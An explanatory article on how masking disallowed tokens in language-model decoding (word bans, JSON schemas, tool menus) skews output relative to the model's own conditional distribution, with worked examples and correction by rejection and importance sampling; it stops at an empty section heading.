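# Whether masking disallowed tokens distorts what a language model would otherwise say

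## What a token mask does and what its output is compared with

Token masking controls what a language model can write. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token mask sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, and the program running the model picks from those that remain. Developers use masks to keep certain words out of a reply, to make output fit a format that other software can read, and to limit the actions open to an AI agent. The output obeys the rule because the program can't pick a forbidden token. The effect on the rest of the text is harder to determine, since the model has to continue from a word it might rarely have produced without the mask.

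### From logits to text

A language model generates text in tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it processes the text so far, called the prefix, and computes a number called a logit for every token in its fixed vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. The program then chooses a token, adds it to the prefix and repeats the process.

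A language model can always take the most likely next token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the difference with continuations of "Once upon a time". Taking the most likely token each time gives a continuation about a young girl in a small village, while one sampled continuation is "the rivers ran backwards and the fish learned to fly".

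Suppose the prefix is "To make soup, you'll need a", the vocabulary holds only four tokens, and the rule forbids "pot". The mask adds minus infinity to the logit of "pot" before the softmax. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, "pot" gets zero probability, and the probabilities of the other three tokens sum to one.

| Token | Logit | Probability before the mask | Probability after the mask |
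|---|---|---|---|
| pot | 2 | 0.64 | 0 |
| saucepan | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| ladle | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| stove | −1 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The model had placed 0.36 of its probability on allowed tokens (the allowed mass, written α), and the mask removed the other 0.64 (the masked mass). Each allowed token's probability is then multiplied by 1/α, or about 2.8. Saucepan is therefore still *e* times as likely as ladle, as it was before the mask. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) likewise notes that, at a fixed prefix, banning words leaves the ratio between any two allowed tokens unchanged.

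Within a single step, the mask does not reorder the tokens it permits, but it can still move a great deal of probability. The largest change it makes to the chance of any group of next tokens equals the masked mass, here 0.64. If the program always takes the most likely token, the mask changes the choice only when that token is forbidden, whereas under sampling any masked mass shifts the odds. The larger effects come in later steps. Once "saucepan" is in the prefix, the model computes every later probability as if the word had always been there, and later masking does not undo that choice.

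A mask of this kind is a hard ban, whereas a soft ban lowers a token's probability without removing it. OpenAI offers both through one setting, the logit bias, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to a token's logit. Adding *b* to a logit multiplies the token's odds by *e* to the power of *b*. A bias of −1 on "pot" would lower its probability from 0.64 to 0.40. A bias of −100 multiplies its odds by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is not zero, but the difference is negligible in practice. The effects of values in between are hard to guess because the scale is exponential. In an older help page, OpenAI settled on +5, which multiplies the odds by about 150, to bring the word "microwave" into recipes. It had found that +1 (about 3 times the odds) often failed to produce the word and that +10 (about 22,000 times) produced it too often.

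### Three kinds of mask

A list of banned words is the simplest mask because it blocks the same tokens at every step. OpenAI currently lets programmers apply such a list through the logit bias on some models in its Chat Completions API. Researchers also apply these lists to open-weight models, whose logits anyone can edit.

A grammar or schema governs the form of the whole output, so after every token the software uses it to work out which tokens may come next. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) illustrates this with JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, and a schema with a single field named "value". An opening brace is valid at the start of the output. Once the model has written a brace, a quotation mark and the letters "val", another brace would break the schema, so the mask removes it. OpenAI had also trained the model on complicated schemas,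 which alone brought it to 93% on the company's benchmark, and the mask raised that to 100%. When a model has learned a format this well, the mask rarely has much to remove.

Schema masks are now common. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists them for the company's latest models, starting with GPT-4o. In *Structured outputs*, Anthropic promises schema-compliant replies from its Claude models through the same technique. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes how SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running models, rely on grammar engines that set the logits of disallowed tokens to minus infinity.

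The third kind of mask limits the model to a menu of permitted actions. An AI agent acts by writing tool calls, which are short structured requests to outside software, such as to look up the weather or issue a refund. OpenAI's *Function calling*, whose examples use GPT-6 Astra, lets a developer require a tool call, force a particular tool, or restrict the model to a subset of the tools it has been told about. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* has a mode in which the model can produce only function calls, with names from an approved list. A developer can enforce such a menu with a token mask. XGrammar's *Tool Calling and Reasoning*, the documentation of an open-source grammar engine, shows the menu written directly into the grammar. OpenAI's guide does not state how the company enforces its own menu. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says that the company constrains token sampling so that the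 arguments inside a call fit the tool's schema.

All of these constraints define a set of valid next tokens for each prefix, and *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) uses that definition for grammars, JSON schemas and tool-call formats. One kind of constraint can therefore conflict with another. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* points out that some agents mark a tool call with special tags. If a developer switches on a JSON schema that doesn't allow those tags, the agent cannot call a tool, even though nobody meant to prevent it.

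### Why a word ban is hard to write in tokens

A grammar engine can check a brace exactly, but a banned word is harder to enforce because the rule concerns words and the mask acts on tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) notes that tokenizers split text by statistical criteria, without regard to meaning. In the vocabulary used on OpenAI's older help page, "time" was token 2435 and "time" with a space in front was token 640, so a ban had to cover both. With both banned, "Once upon a" was followed by "midnight dreary", as in Edgar Allan Poe's *The Raven*. Capitalizing a letter can also change the token.

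Many words have no token of their own, and any word can be spelled with more than one sequence of tokens. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) gives the example of "sampler", which a tokenizer might always split into "sam" and "pler", although "sa", "mp" and "ler" also spell it, as do several other combinations. Masking only the usual pieces still lets the model produce the word from other pieces, but masking every possible piece interferes with other words that share them.

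Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, measured that damage with the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using the forbidden words on the card. They took 194 Italian cards and reduced each forbidden word to its stem, because the game also forbids related forms. They then banned every token that began with a stem or formed the beginning of one. This removed an average of 469 tokens per card from a vocabulary of 262,145. One card forbade the exclamation *per la miseria*, and the procedure treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as forbidden stems. For that card, it masked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words such as *larghezza* ("width").

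Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B used a forbidden word outright in 52.1% of its descriptions without the ban and in none with it. But a fixed list blocks a token regardless of context, even when the token would be part of a different word or the forbidden word would be harmless in that sentence.

Candussio and colleagues also tried a more selective version. The model writes freely until it completes a word, and the software compares the word's stem with the forbidden stems. If they match, the software returns to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position only, and lets the model continue, so *per* and *la* stay available elsewhere. Gemma again produced no violations. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, with its reasoning switched on, still used a forbidden word in 1.0% of descriptions. Neither version restricts meaning, so a model that cannot write "pot" may write "saucepan"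 instead.

### Two meanings of "otherwise"

Whether a mask distorts what the model would otherwise say depends on what "otherwise" means. It could mean with no rule in force, or with the rule in force but the model's relative probabilities unchanged among the texts that obey it. Three probability distributions over whole texts distinguish these two meanings.

The unconstrained distribution, *p*, gives each text the probability that the model would write it with nothing masked. That probability is the product of the next-token probabilities along the text. The masked distribution, *q*, gives the probabilities of whole texts when a mask acts at every step. Each step divides by its own allowed mass, so a text *y* of *n* tokens that obeys the rule has

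q(y) = p(y) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ).

The conditional distribution, *g*, takes *p*, deletes every text that breaks the rule, and rescales what is left once:

g(y) = p(y) / Z.

*Z* is the acceptance probability, the chance that a text sampled from *p* obeys the rule. *g* multiplies the probability of every permitted text by the same factor, so a permitted text that is twice as likely as another under *p* is still twice as likely under *g*. Under *q*, the factor varies between texts because it depends on how much probability the mask removes at each step. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that *q* and *g* can therefore differ.

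A mask's output can match *g* exactly and still be far from *p*. Suppose the soup sentence ends after one more word. The probabilities in the right-hand column of the table are then those of both *q* and *g*, because with only one step there is only one allowed mass to divide by. But the mask has removed "pot", the model's usual answer. At a single step, the output can also match *p* but not *g*. If the rule permits every likely first word, the mask leaves the first word's probabilities as they were in *p*, while *g* shifts them towards openings that the model tends to finish within the rule.

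Over whole texts there is a simple relation between the three. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another: KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) over texts drawn from *q*. On every permitted text *p* equals *Z* times *g*, and substituting that gives

KL(q‖p) = log(1/Z) + KL(q‖g).

Any method that always obeys the rule diverges from the original model by at least log(1/*Z*), and *g* diverges by exactly that much. The remaining term is the extra divergence from enforcing the rule token by token. In the one-word soup example, *Z* is 0.36, so the unavoidable part is about 1.03 (in natural logarithms) and the extra part is zero. For a schema that the model would satisfy 93% of the time, the unavoidable part is only 0.07.

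The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer who needs valid JSON can ignore the invalid outputs in *p* and compare the masked outputs with *g*, to see whether they are as good as the model's own valid ones. An overseer may instead want to know the model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to say or do when nothing is masked, including things it would say only rarely. The baseline is then *p*, because the forbidden outputs are part of the evidence.

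### Greedy masking, stopping and retrying

Researchers often call ordinary masking greedy, which is confusing because "greedy decoding" usually means always taking the most likely token. In greedy masking, the software checks whether a token is allowed now without considering what the model is likely to write next. A grammar engine does look ahead, admitting a token only if some valid ending exists, but it ignores how probable that ending is. A program can sample at random and still mask greedily. Candussio and colleagues combined greedy masking with greedy decoding, always taking the most likely token that the ban allowed.

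Other guardrails do not change the model's probabilities. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes stream guardrails, in which a separate classifier checks each token as it appears and ends the reply at the first one it classifies as unsafe. The classifier can ignore context just as a word list does, and may stop at "overdose" in a passage about preventing overdoses. But the model generated everything before the cut under *p*, and the guardrail does not substitute other text for what it cuts.

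A guardrail can also accept or reject the finished text as a whole, which is how *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail. If the program samples a new text from scratch after each rejection and keeps the first that passes, its output follows *g* exactly. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is barely more than one for a format the model almost always produces correctly and a thousand for a rule its output satisfies one time in a thousand. OpenAI mentions repeated retrying as one way developers coped with malformed output before schema masks were available.

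## How masking departs from the model's own conditional distribution

Retrying until a text passes reproduces *g* exactly, but it can take hundreds or thousands of attempts. Masking produces a permitted text on the first attempt, but it samples from *q*, which can favor texts that are rare under *g*.

### Where the difference comes from

Call the product of the allowed masses along a text C(y). For any permitted text, q(y) = p(y) / C(y) and g(y) = p(y) / Z, so

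q(y) / g(y) = Z / C(y).

Because p(y) cancels, whether the mask produces a text too often depends only on how much probability it removed along the way. *Z* is also the average of C(y) over the texts the mask produces, because q(y) × C(y) equals p(y), and p(y) summed over all permitted texts is *Z*. The mask therefore overproduces texts along which it removed more probability than average and underproduces those along which it removed less.

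*q* and *g* are identical when C(y) is the same for every permitted text, and a rigid format can come close to this. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* discusses a JSON object with a single field, "answer", and a one-token value. The format fixes every token before the value, so the mask removes the same amount of probability there whichever answer follows. In one test, which asked for *x* in 3(2x − 1) = 81, the allowed mass stayed below 0.53 throughout and was near zero for the first few tokens. *q* is therefore far from *p*, since the model would normally have begun in prose. But *g* has to begin with the same tokens as *q*, so it is almost as far from *p*. *q* and *g* can differ only if the model is more likely to close the object properly after some answers than after others.

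Differences in length are enough to make *q* differ from *g*. Suppose the mask removes 5% of the probability at every step. C(y) is then 0.36 for a text of 20 tokens and 0.08 for one of 50, so the longer text's probability relative to the shorter one's is 4.7 times as high under *q* as under *g*. The unmasked model can break the rule at each extra token, which makes long texts rarer under *g* but not under *q*. A loss of 5% per step is realistic. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) examined a task in which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had to write a short program in a restricted language. The model gave 36% of its first-token probability to two commands that could not start a valid answer. At later positions, it consistently gave 2–8% to invalid tokens.

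The mismatch also appears in the choice of a single token. Let *h* be the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from a prefix, ends up obeying the rule. To follow *g*, a program would multiply each candidate token's probability by the value of *h* after that token, then rescale. A mask instead multiplies by one if any valid ending exists and by zero if none does. Alpay and Senturk prove that the two procedures agree at a prefix exactly when *h* is the same after every allowed token. Computing *h* exactly requires summing the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical for a language model even when the rule is simple.

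### Seventeen permitted strings

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 0 must be 00000, while one that starts with 1 can continue in any way, so the grammar permits 17 of the 32 possible strings. The model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step. Every string therefore has probability 1/32 under *p*, *Z* is 17/32, and *g* gives each permitted string probability 1/17.

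Both digits are allowed at the first step, so half of the masked strings start with 0. After that 0, the mask removes half of the probability at each of the four remaining steps. C(00000) is therefore 1/16, and

q(00000) = (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2.

Masking removes no tokens along the other 16 strings, so their C(y) is 1 and each keeps its original probability of 1/32. Masked decoding produces 00000 half the time, 8.5 times as often as sampling from *g* would.

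The error grows with length. If the same grammar applied to strings of 20 digits, masking would still produce all zeros half the time, whereas *g* would do so about once in 524,000 strings.

A stricter rule does not necessarily cause a larger error. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses strings of three binary digits that must contain exactly one 1. This rule forbids five of the eight strings, a larger share than in the 17-string grammar. *g* gives 001, 010 and 100 a probability of 1/3 each, while the mask gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. These probabilities differ by at most a factor of 1.5, because the permitted endings are spread more evenly between the two first digits than in the 17-string grammar.

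### A guardrail that acts at the last word

The same thing can happen with a word ban. Suppose a guardrail forbids "pot", and a model asked how to heat soup has two openings. Opening A, "Boil it in a", has probability 0.6 and leads to "pot" 90% of the time and to "saucepan" otherwise. Opening B, "Microwave it in a", has probability 0.4 and leads to "pot" 10% of the time and to "bowl" otherwise. For simplicity, each opening counts as a single token.

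The outputs that satisfy the rule are boiling the soup in a saucepan, which has probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and microwaving it in a bowl, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Their sum is *Z* = 0.42.

| Permitted text | p | C | q | g | q/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil it in a saucepan | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 4.2 |
| Microwave it in a bowl | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

Neither opening contains the banned word, so the mask removes nothing at the first step, and the model chooses the opening about boiling the soup as often as it would without a guardrail. The mask intervenes only at the last step, where it blocks "pot". Of the unmasked model's outputs that avoid "pot", however, six out of seven are about microwaving the soup, and *g* keeps that proportion.

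Whether *g* is the better output depends on the purpose. If boiling is good advice and only the word "pot" is unwelcome, "Boil it in a saucepan" may serve the reader well. But if the operator banned the word to keep the model away from a subject, the mask changes only the final word and leaves the words leading up to that subject in place.

*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from online shopping. A customer asks for something related to soccer shoes, and the catalog contains soccer gloves, used shirts and used soccer shoes, but no new soccer shoes. The model starts with "soccer" 60% of the time and would usually continue with "shoes". The mask forbids "shoes" after "soccer", so the model has to write "gloves". The masked model recommends soccer gloves 60% of the time and used soccer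 shoes 36% of the time, although the unmasked model would write "used soccer shoes" more than five times as often as "soccer gloves".

### Separating the cost of the rule from the cost of enforcement

The divergence of masked texts from the unmasked model has two parts, the cost of the rule itself and the avoidable cost of enforcing it token by token:

KL(q‖p) = −log Z + KL(q‖g).

With logarithms to base 2 the divergences come out in bits, and one bit corresponds to a factor of two in probability.

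| Example | Z | Total, KL(q‖p) | Cost of the rule, −log Z | Avoidable cost, KL(q‖g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one 1 in three digits | 0.38 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 0.08 |
| Seventeen permitted strings | 0.53 | 2.00 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Soup without "pot" | 0.42 | 2.05 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

The rule about a single 1 requires the largest change to the model's distribution and causes almost no avoidable change. For the 17-string grammar, more than half of the total change is avoidable.

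KL(q‖p) can also be computed step by step. A step with allowed mass α contributes log(1/α), and summing these contributions for each masked text, then averaging over masked texts, gives KL(q‖p). *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* calls this sum a "projection tax". In the 17-string grammar, it is four bits for 00000 and zero for every other string. Since 00000 makes up half of the output, the average is two bits. A high projection tax does not by itself show that short-sighted enforcement caused the divergence, because the sum includes the divergence that any method of enforcing the rule would cause. In the one-field JSON format, the rule accounts for nearly all of the sum.

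The word "projection" refers to a property of each step. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that, for any distribution *r* over the allowed next tokens,

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) − log α,

where *p* and *q* here stand for the next-token probabilities before and after masking. KL(r‖q) is never negative and is zero only when *r* equals *q*. No other way of choosing an allowed token therefore stays closer to the model at that step.

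Taking the closest option at every step does not lead to *g*, the closest distribution over whole texts. In the soup example, the mask causes no divergence at the opening and 2.05 bits at the last word. *g* moves probability towards the microwave from the start, which adds 0.65 bits at the opening but reduces the divergence at the last word to 0.60, for a total of 1.25 bits.

### How large the gap can become

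Ye and colleagues prove that, for any forbidden mass 1 − Z, there is some model and some rule for which KL(g‖q) is at least of the order of log(1/Z). The forbidden mass is the probability that the unmasked model breaks the rule. This divergence averages over texts drawn from *g*, so it runs in the opposite direction from the one in the table.

The proof uses two-token texts, a vocabulary of two tokens and one forbidden pair. Suppose the model starts with token 2 in 90% of texts and then almost always completes the forbidden pair. The mask allows token 2 at the start but then forces the only other ending, so 90% of masked outputs are the same text, which hardly ever occurs under the model's conditional distribution *g*. As that text's probability under the unmasked model *p* approaches zero, the divergence KL(*g*‖*q*) from the masked distribution *q* approaches log 10, or 3.3 bits.

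Ye and colleagues conclude that the bias is universal across models and tasks, but the theorem shows only that a bad case exists for every forbidden mass. A rule can have a large forbidden mass without being a bad case. For example, if a text is only one word long, a mask can remove 64% of the probability and still match *g* exactly.

KL(g‖q) also cannot exceed log(1/Z), because C(y) is never more than 1 and so no permitted text can be more than 1/Z times as likely under *g* as under *q*. The construction in the proof is therefore close to this limit. For a format that the model follows 93% of the time without a mask, KL(g‖q) is at most 0.10 bits.

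There is no such limit on KL(q‖g), which averages over the texts the mask produces. In the 20-digit version of the string grammar, *Z* is about one half and KL(g‖q) is about one bit, but KL(q‖g) is 8.5 bits. The mask still produces the ordinary strings about half as often as it should, which keeps KL(g‖q) modest, but the other half of its output is a string that *g* would almost never produce, which makes KL(q‖g) large. KL(q‖g) is usually more relevant to someone reading masked output.

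Alpay and Senturk show that KL(q‖g) at a single step is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest values of *h* among the allowed tokens. In the soup example, *h* is 0.1 after the opening about boiling and 0.9 after the one about microwaving, which gives an upper bound of 3.17 bits, while the actual divergence is 0.80 bits. The bound is loose, but it identifies the risky steps, where some allowed tokens usually lead to a valid ending and others rarely do.

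### Measurements on real grammars

Özgü and colleagues measured KL(g‖q) for Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, with the mask applied by a standard program called SynCode. Their main test used 14 grammars for logical formulas about bit-vectors, which are fixed-length rows of binary digits. For each grammar, they drew 1,000 texts from the unmasked model and kept the valid ones. They calculated the exact probability of each valid text with and without the mask, and rescaled both sets of probabilities to sum to one.

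The divergence ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 across the 14 grammars. It was 0.114 or less on nine of them and 0.248 or more on the other five. On four SQL database queries, it ranged from 0.060 to 0.418. Calculated with natural logarithms, the usual default, the divergence is 0.06 for the three-digit example, 0.45 for the soup and 0.47 for the 17 strings. Plain masking was close to *g* on most of these grammars, but on a substantial minority it was about as far off as in the examples built to show the problem.

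These figures may still be too low, because the calculation covers only texts that appeared among the 1,000 unmasked samples. It leaves out any text that the model often produces with the mask but almost never without it. In the 20-digit grammar, 1,000 samples would almost certainly not include the string of zeros. All the strings that did appear would be equally likely under both distributions, so the measured divergence would be zero even though half of the masked output was wrong.

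Other researchers compare masked samples with *p*, because *g* depends on *Z*, which is unknown. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues justify this in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) with the decomposition above. The rule itself causes the same amount of distortion for every method that always obeys it, so a difference between two methods' scores reflects a difference in avoidable distortion. *AdapTrack* (2025) relies on the same reasoning.

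In one test, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for test scripts for the SQLite database engine. Without masking, only 2 of 500 scripts fitted the grammar. That puts the negative log probability of fitting the grammar at roughly eight bits, although two successes are too few for a precise estimate. Drawing more masked samples did not bring their distribution closer to the model's conditional distribution, *g*. On a set of bit-vector problems, ten rounds of correction reduced the measured divergence by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1, depending on the method.

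Parys and colleagues compared masking with a sampler that follows *g* exactly, on 1,034 questions that the model had to translate into SQL. Masking's divergence from *p* was 3.2 times as high. The exact sampler has no avoidable divergence by definition, so 3.2 is not a ratio of avoidable divergence. Its score is above zero because of the divergence that the rule requires and the error from using a limited number of samples. Masking's score includes both, so the ratio understates how much of the difference comes from short-sighted enforcement.

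### Always taking the likeliest token

The formulas assume that the program draws each token at random from the model's own probabilities, with a temperature of 1 and no cutoff for unlikely tokens. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, and a temperature above 1 flattens them. The formulas still hold at other temperatures, but *p* stands for the sharpened or flattened distribution.

If the program always takes the most likely allowed token, it produces the same text every time, so there is no spread of outputs to compare with *g*. When the mask changes the model's usual text, the result may not be the most likely permitted text. In the soup example, the program picks the opening about boiling because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then has to write "saucepan". The unmasked model is six times as likely to write "Microwave it in a bowl" as it is to write that text.

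In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) describe how masking can lead a model into a trap. In their example, the model would normally describe something as a "great" or "huge" success, but the grammar forbids both adjectives. The model instead picks "real", the most likely allowed word, and continues with "disaster", even though "major success" was also allowed and would have been correct. The allowed mass can indicate a risk of such a trap but cannot predict whether one will occur. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, whose main experiments always take the most likely token, therefore treats the projection account as a diagnostic, not a guarantee about any particular output.

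Beam search can sometimes avoid this problem by keeping several partial texts at each step instead of one, but the result depends on whether it ranks them by masked or unmasked probabilities. After masking, "Boil it in a saucepan" scores 0.60 and "Microwave it in a bowl" scores 0.40, so a search that ranks by masked probabilities still returns the saucepan sentence. Under the unmasked probabilities, the bowl sentence ranks higher, with 0.36 against 0.06. Tuccio and colleagues use unmasked probabilities to score candidate texts during training, because rescaling can give a high score to a text that is unlikely under the model. They also note that the most probable text is not always the best, since it can be a generic answer that leaves out much of the input.

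### Texts that run out of room

The formulas also assume that every masked text reaches a valid ending. Most grammar engines check that a valid ending exists, but not that it will fit within the program's token limit. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps opening braces in a JSON object. The mask allows each brace because the model could still close them all later, but the output is invalid if the model reaches the limit first.

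Dang and colleagues tested running several masked texts in parallel and reweighting them as they grew, using function calls written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a limit of 128 tokens. Increasing the number of texts from four to 16 raised the share of valid JSON calls from 95.3% to 95.4%, and the share of valid calls in a Python-like format from 98.1% to 99.2%. They then changed the mask to allow a token only if a valid ending would fit in the remaining space. Every output was then valid, and generation was 10% slower than with no mask, compared with 8% slower for the ordinary mask. The new mask still ignores how probable each ending is, so it does not make *q* equal to *g*.

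Without a limit, a masked text may never end. Parys and colleagues mention the same problem with brackets that open repeatedly. An unmasked model would soon leave such a loop by writing something else, but if the grammar forbids everything else the model is likely to write, the loop continues.

When some masked texts are unfinished, the ratio Z / C(y) still holds for each finished one, but KL(q‖g) becomes infinite because *q* gives some probability to outputs that *g* excludes. A useful comparison then has to report the share of unfinished outputs separately and calculate the divergence only for the finished ones.

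A word ban has no brackets to close, so a text cut off by the length limit still obeys it. But a short limit can change what *g* favors, because a text can avoid "pot" by ending before the word would come up. *g* then gives extra probability to openings that take longer to reach the word, while the mask does not change the probabilities of the openings.

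## Correcting the bias with rejection and importance sampling

Rejection sampling lets the model write without a mask and keeps only the texts that obey the rule. Importance sampling keeps the mask, then reweights each text to correct for the probability that the mask removed. Both methods target *g*, the model's own distribution restricted to permitted texts, and both usually need more than one draft.

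### Discarding texts that break the rule

In rejection sampling, the program draws complete texts from the unmasked model, starting again from the first token each time, until one satisfies the constraint. In the soup example, 100 unmasked drafts would contain on average 54 that boil the soup in a pot, 6 that boil it in a saucepan, 4 that microwave it in a pot and 36 that microwave it in a bowl. The program discards the 58 that mention a pot. Of the remaining 42, 6 use the saucepan, or 14%, which matches its probability under *g*.

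The same holds for any rule. The chance that the first *k* − 1 attempts fail and attempt *k* produces a particular permitted text *y* is (1 − Z)ᵏ⁻¹ × p(y). Summing this over every *k* gives p(y)/Z, which is g(y). The average number of attempts is 1/Z, but the actual number varies a good deal.

| Z | Average attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of success | Average time at two seconds per attempt |
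|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.4 | 6 | 5 seconds |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 3 minutes |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 23 days |

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) also shows that the acceptance rate determines the divergence that the rule requires, so each additional bit of divergence doubles the average number of attempts. A developer can reduce the number of attempts by sampling from a substitute model that breaks the rule less often, such as the same model with the rule stated in its prompt. The accepted texts then follow the substitute's conditional distribution, which may differ from *g*.

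Parys and colleagues counted the attempts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needed 793 attempts to produce 100 valid molecules in a chemical notation. In a test that asked for XML files, 2,000 attempts did not produce 100 valid ones. On the SQL questions, the model needed only 2.06 attempts per question on average.

Their own method, constrained adaptive rejection sampling, reduces the waste and remains exact. It records which beginnings cannot lead to a valid text and subtracts their probability from later attempts. Suppose the first soup draft is "Boil it in a pot". The program removes that text, which had probability 0.54, and rescales the other probabilities. The next attempt starts by boiling the soup 13% of the time, down from 60%, and succeeds 91% of the time, up from 42%. The two permitted texts keep their ratio of one to six, because the program has removed only a text it would have discarded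 anyway.

The method also uses the mask's information about tokens that the model did not choose. Parys and colleagues give the example of sums made of zeros and ones, where the model writes the invalid beginning "0++". Ruling out only that beginning removes 9% of the probability from later attempts, while ruling out every forbidden token at each position up to that point removes 63%. With this pruning, the molecules took 183 attempts and the XML files took 440.

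With pruning, the SQL questions took 1.11 attempts each, or about 112 extra attempts over 1,034 questions, so at most about one question in nine failed on its first attempt. The same limit applies to plain rejection, because both methods begin with an ordinary unmasked draft. Plain rejection used roughly 1,090 extra attempts, for an average of 2.06 attempts per question. A large majority of questions therefore succeeded at once, while the rest averaged around ten retries or more.

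Pruning works poorly when the forbidden texts share few beginnings. Parys and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires a particular token at position 20, where each failure rules out only one of a huge number of 19-token beginnings. Banning a word from a long reply probably causes a similar problem, since the model can reach the word through many different sentences.

Rejection sampling also has to restart the whole text after each rejection. If a program keeps "Boil it in a" and redraws only the last word until it gets something other than "pot", 60% of its outputs will say to boil the soup, the same as with the mask. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of token-by-token rejection as a faster way to sample from the masked distribution. It avoids checking a vocabulary of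 more than 100,000 tokens at every step, but it does not by itself correct the bias.

### Weighting masked texts

Importance sampling draws texts from one distribution and weights them so that they stand for another. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, draw from the masked model and weight each text by its unmasked probability divided by its masked probability. Since q(y) = p(y) / C(y), the weight of a permitted text is the product of its allowed masses:

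w(y) = p(y) / q(y) = C(y) = α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ.

Masking already computes every factor in a text's weight, so the program only has to store and multiply them. If a text reaches the length limit before a valid ending, its weight is zero.

The table shows the weights applied to the soup sentences and to the grammar with 17 permitted strings. Multiplying the masked probability by the weight gives the unmasked probability, and rescaling that gives *g*.

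| Permitted text | Masked probability, q | Weight | q × weight | After rescaling, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil it in a saucepan | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Microwave it in a bowl | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| 00000 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the other 16 strings | 1/32 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 |

### A batch of five

In practice, the program has only a batch of masked samples, not the value of *q* for every text. It divides each sample's weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. Suppose the masked model writes five soup sentences, three with the saucepan and two with the bowl. The weights sum to 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.1. The three saucepan sentences make up 0.3 of that 2.1, or 14%, and the average weight is 2.1 / 5 = 0.42. The first figure matches *g* for the saucepan and the second matches *Z* because this batch happens to have the same proportions as *q*, but other batches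 may give different estimates.

| Bowl sentences among the five | Probability of such a batch | Average weight | Reweighted share of the saucepan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average over all batches | | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of *Z*. It may be too high or too low in a single batch, but the errors cancel over many batches. This holds for any rule and batch size because the weight is C(y), whose average over masked texts is *Z*. The reweighted share is biased because it is a ratio of two random sums, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the reweighted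 sample as "consistent (but biased)", where consistent means that it converges to the right answer as the batch grows. In the soup example, the true share is 0.14, and the reweighted share averages 0.60 with one draft, 0.41 with two, 0.22 with five, 0.17 with ten and about 0.145 with 100.

A developer who only wants to know *Z* could instead run the unmasked model and measure the fraction of texts that pass. For the same number of texts, the weights give an estimate that is at least as precise. Each weight lies between zero and one and has mean *Z*, and a quantity with that range and mean varies most when every value is exactly zero or one, as in counting. With 100 soup sentences, the standard error is 0.039 from the weights and 0.049 from counting.

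Estimating *Z* as 1/*N*, where *N* is the attempt on which rejection sampling first succeeds, is a worse method. For the soup, this estimate averages 0.63 instead of 0.42, largely because it equals one whenever the first attempt succeeds. Lipkin and colleagues face the same problem when they estimate the allowed mass at a single step, and they correct it by continuing past the first success. In the simplest version, the program stops at the second success, on attempt *M*, and uses 1/(*M* − 1), which is unbiased.

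### How many drafts are enough

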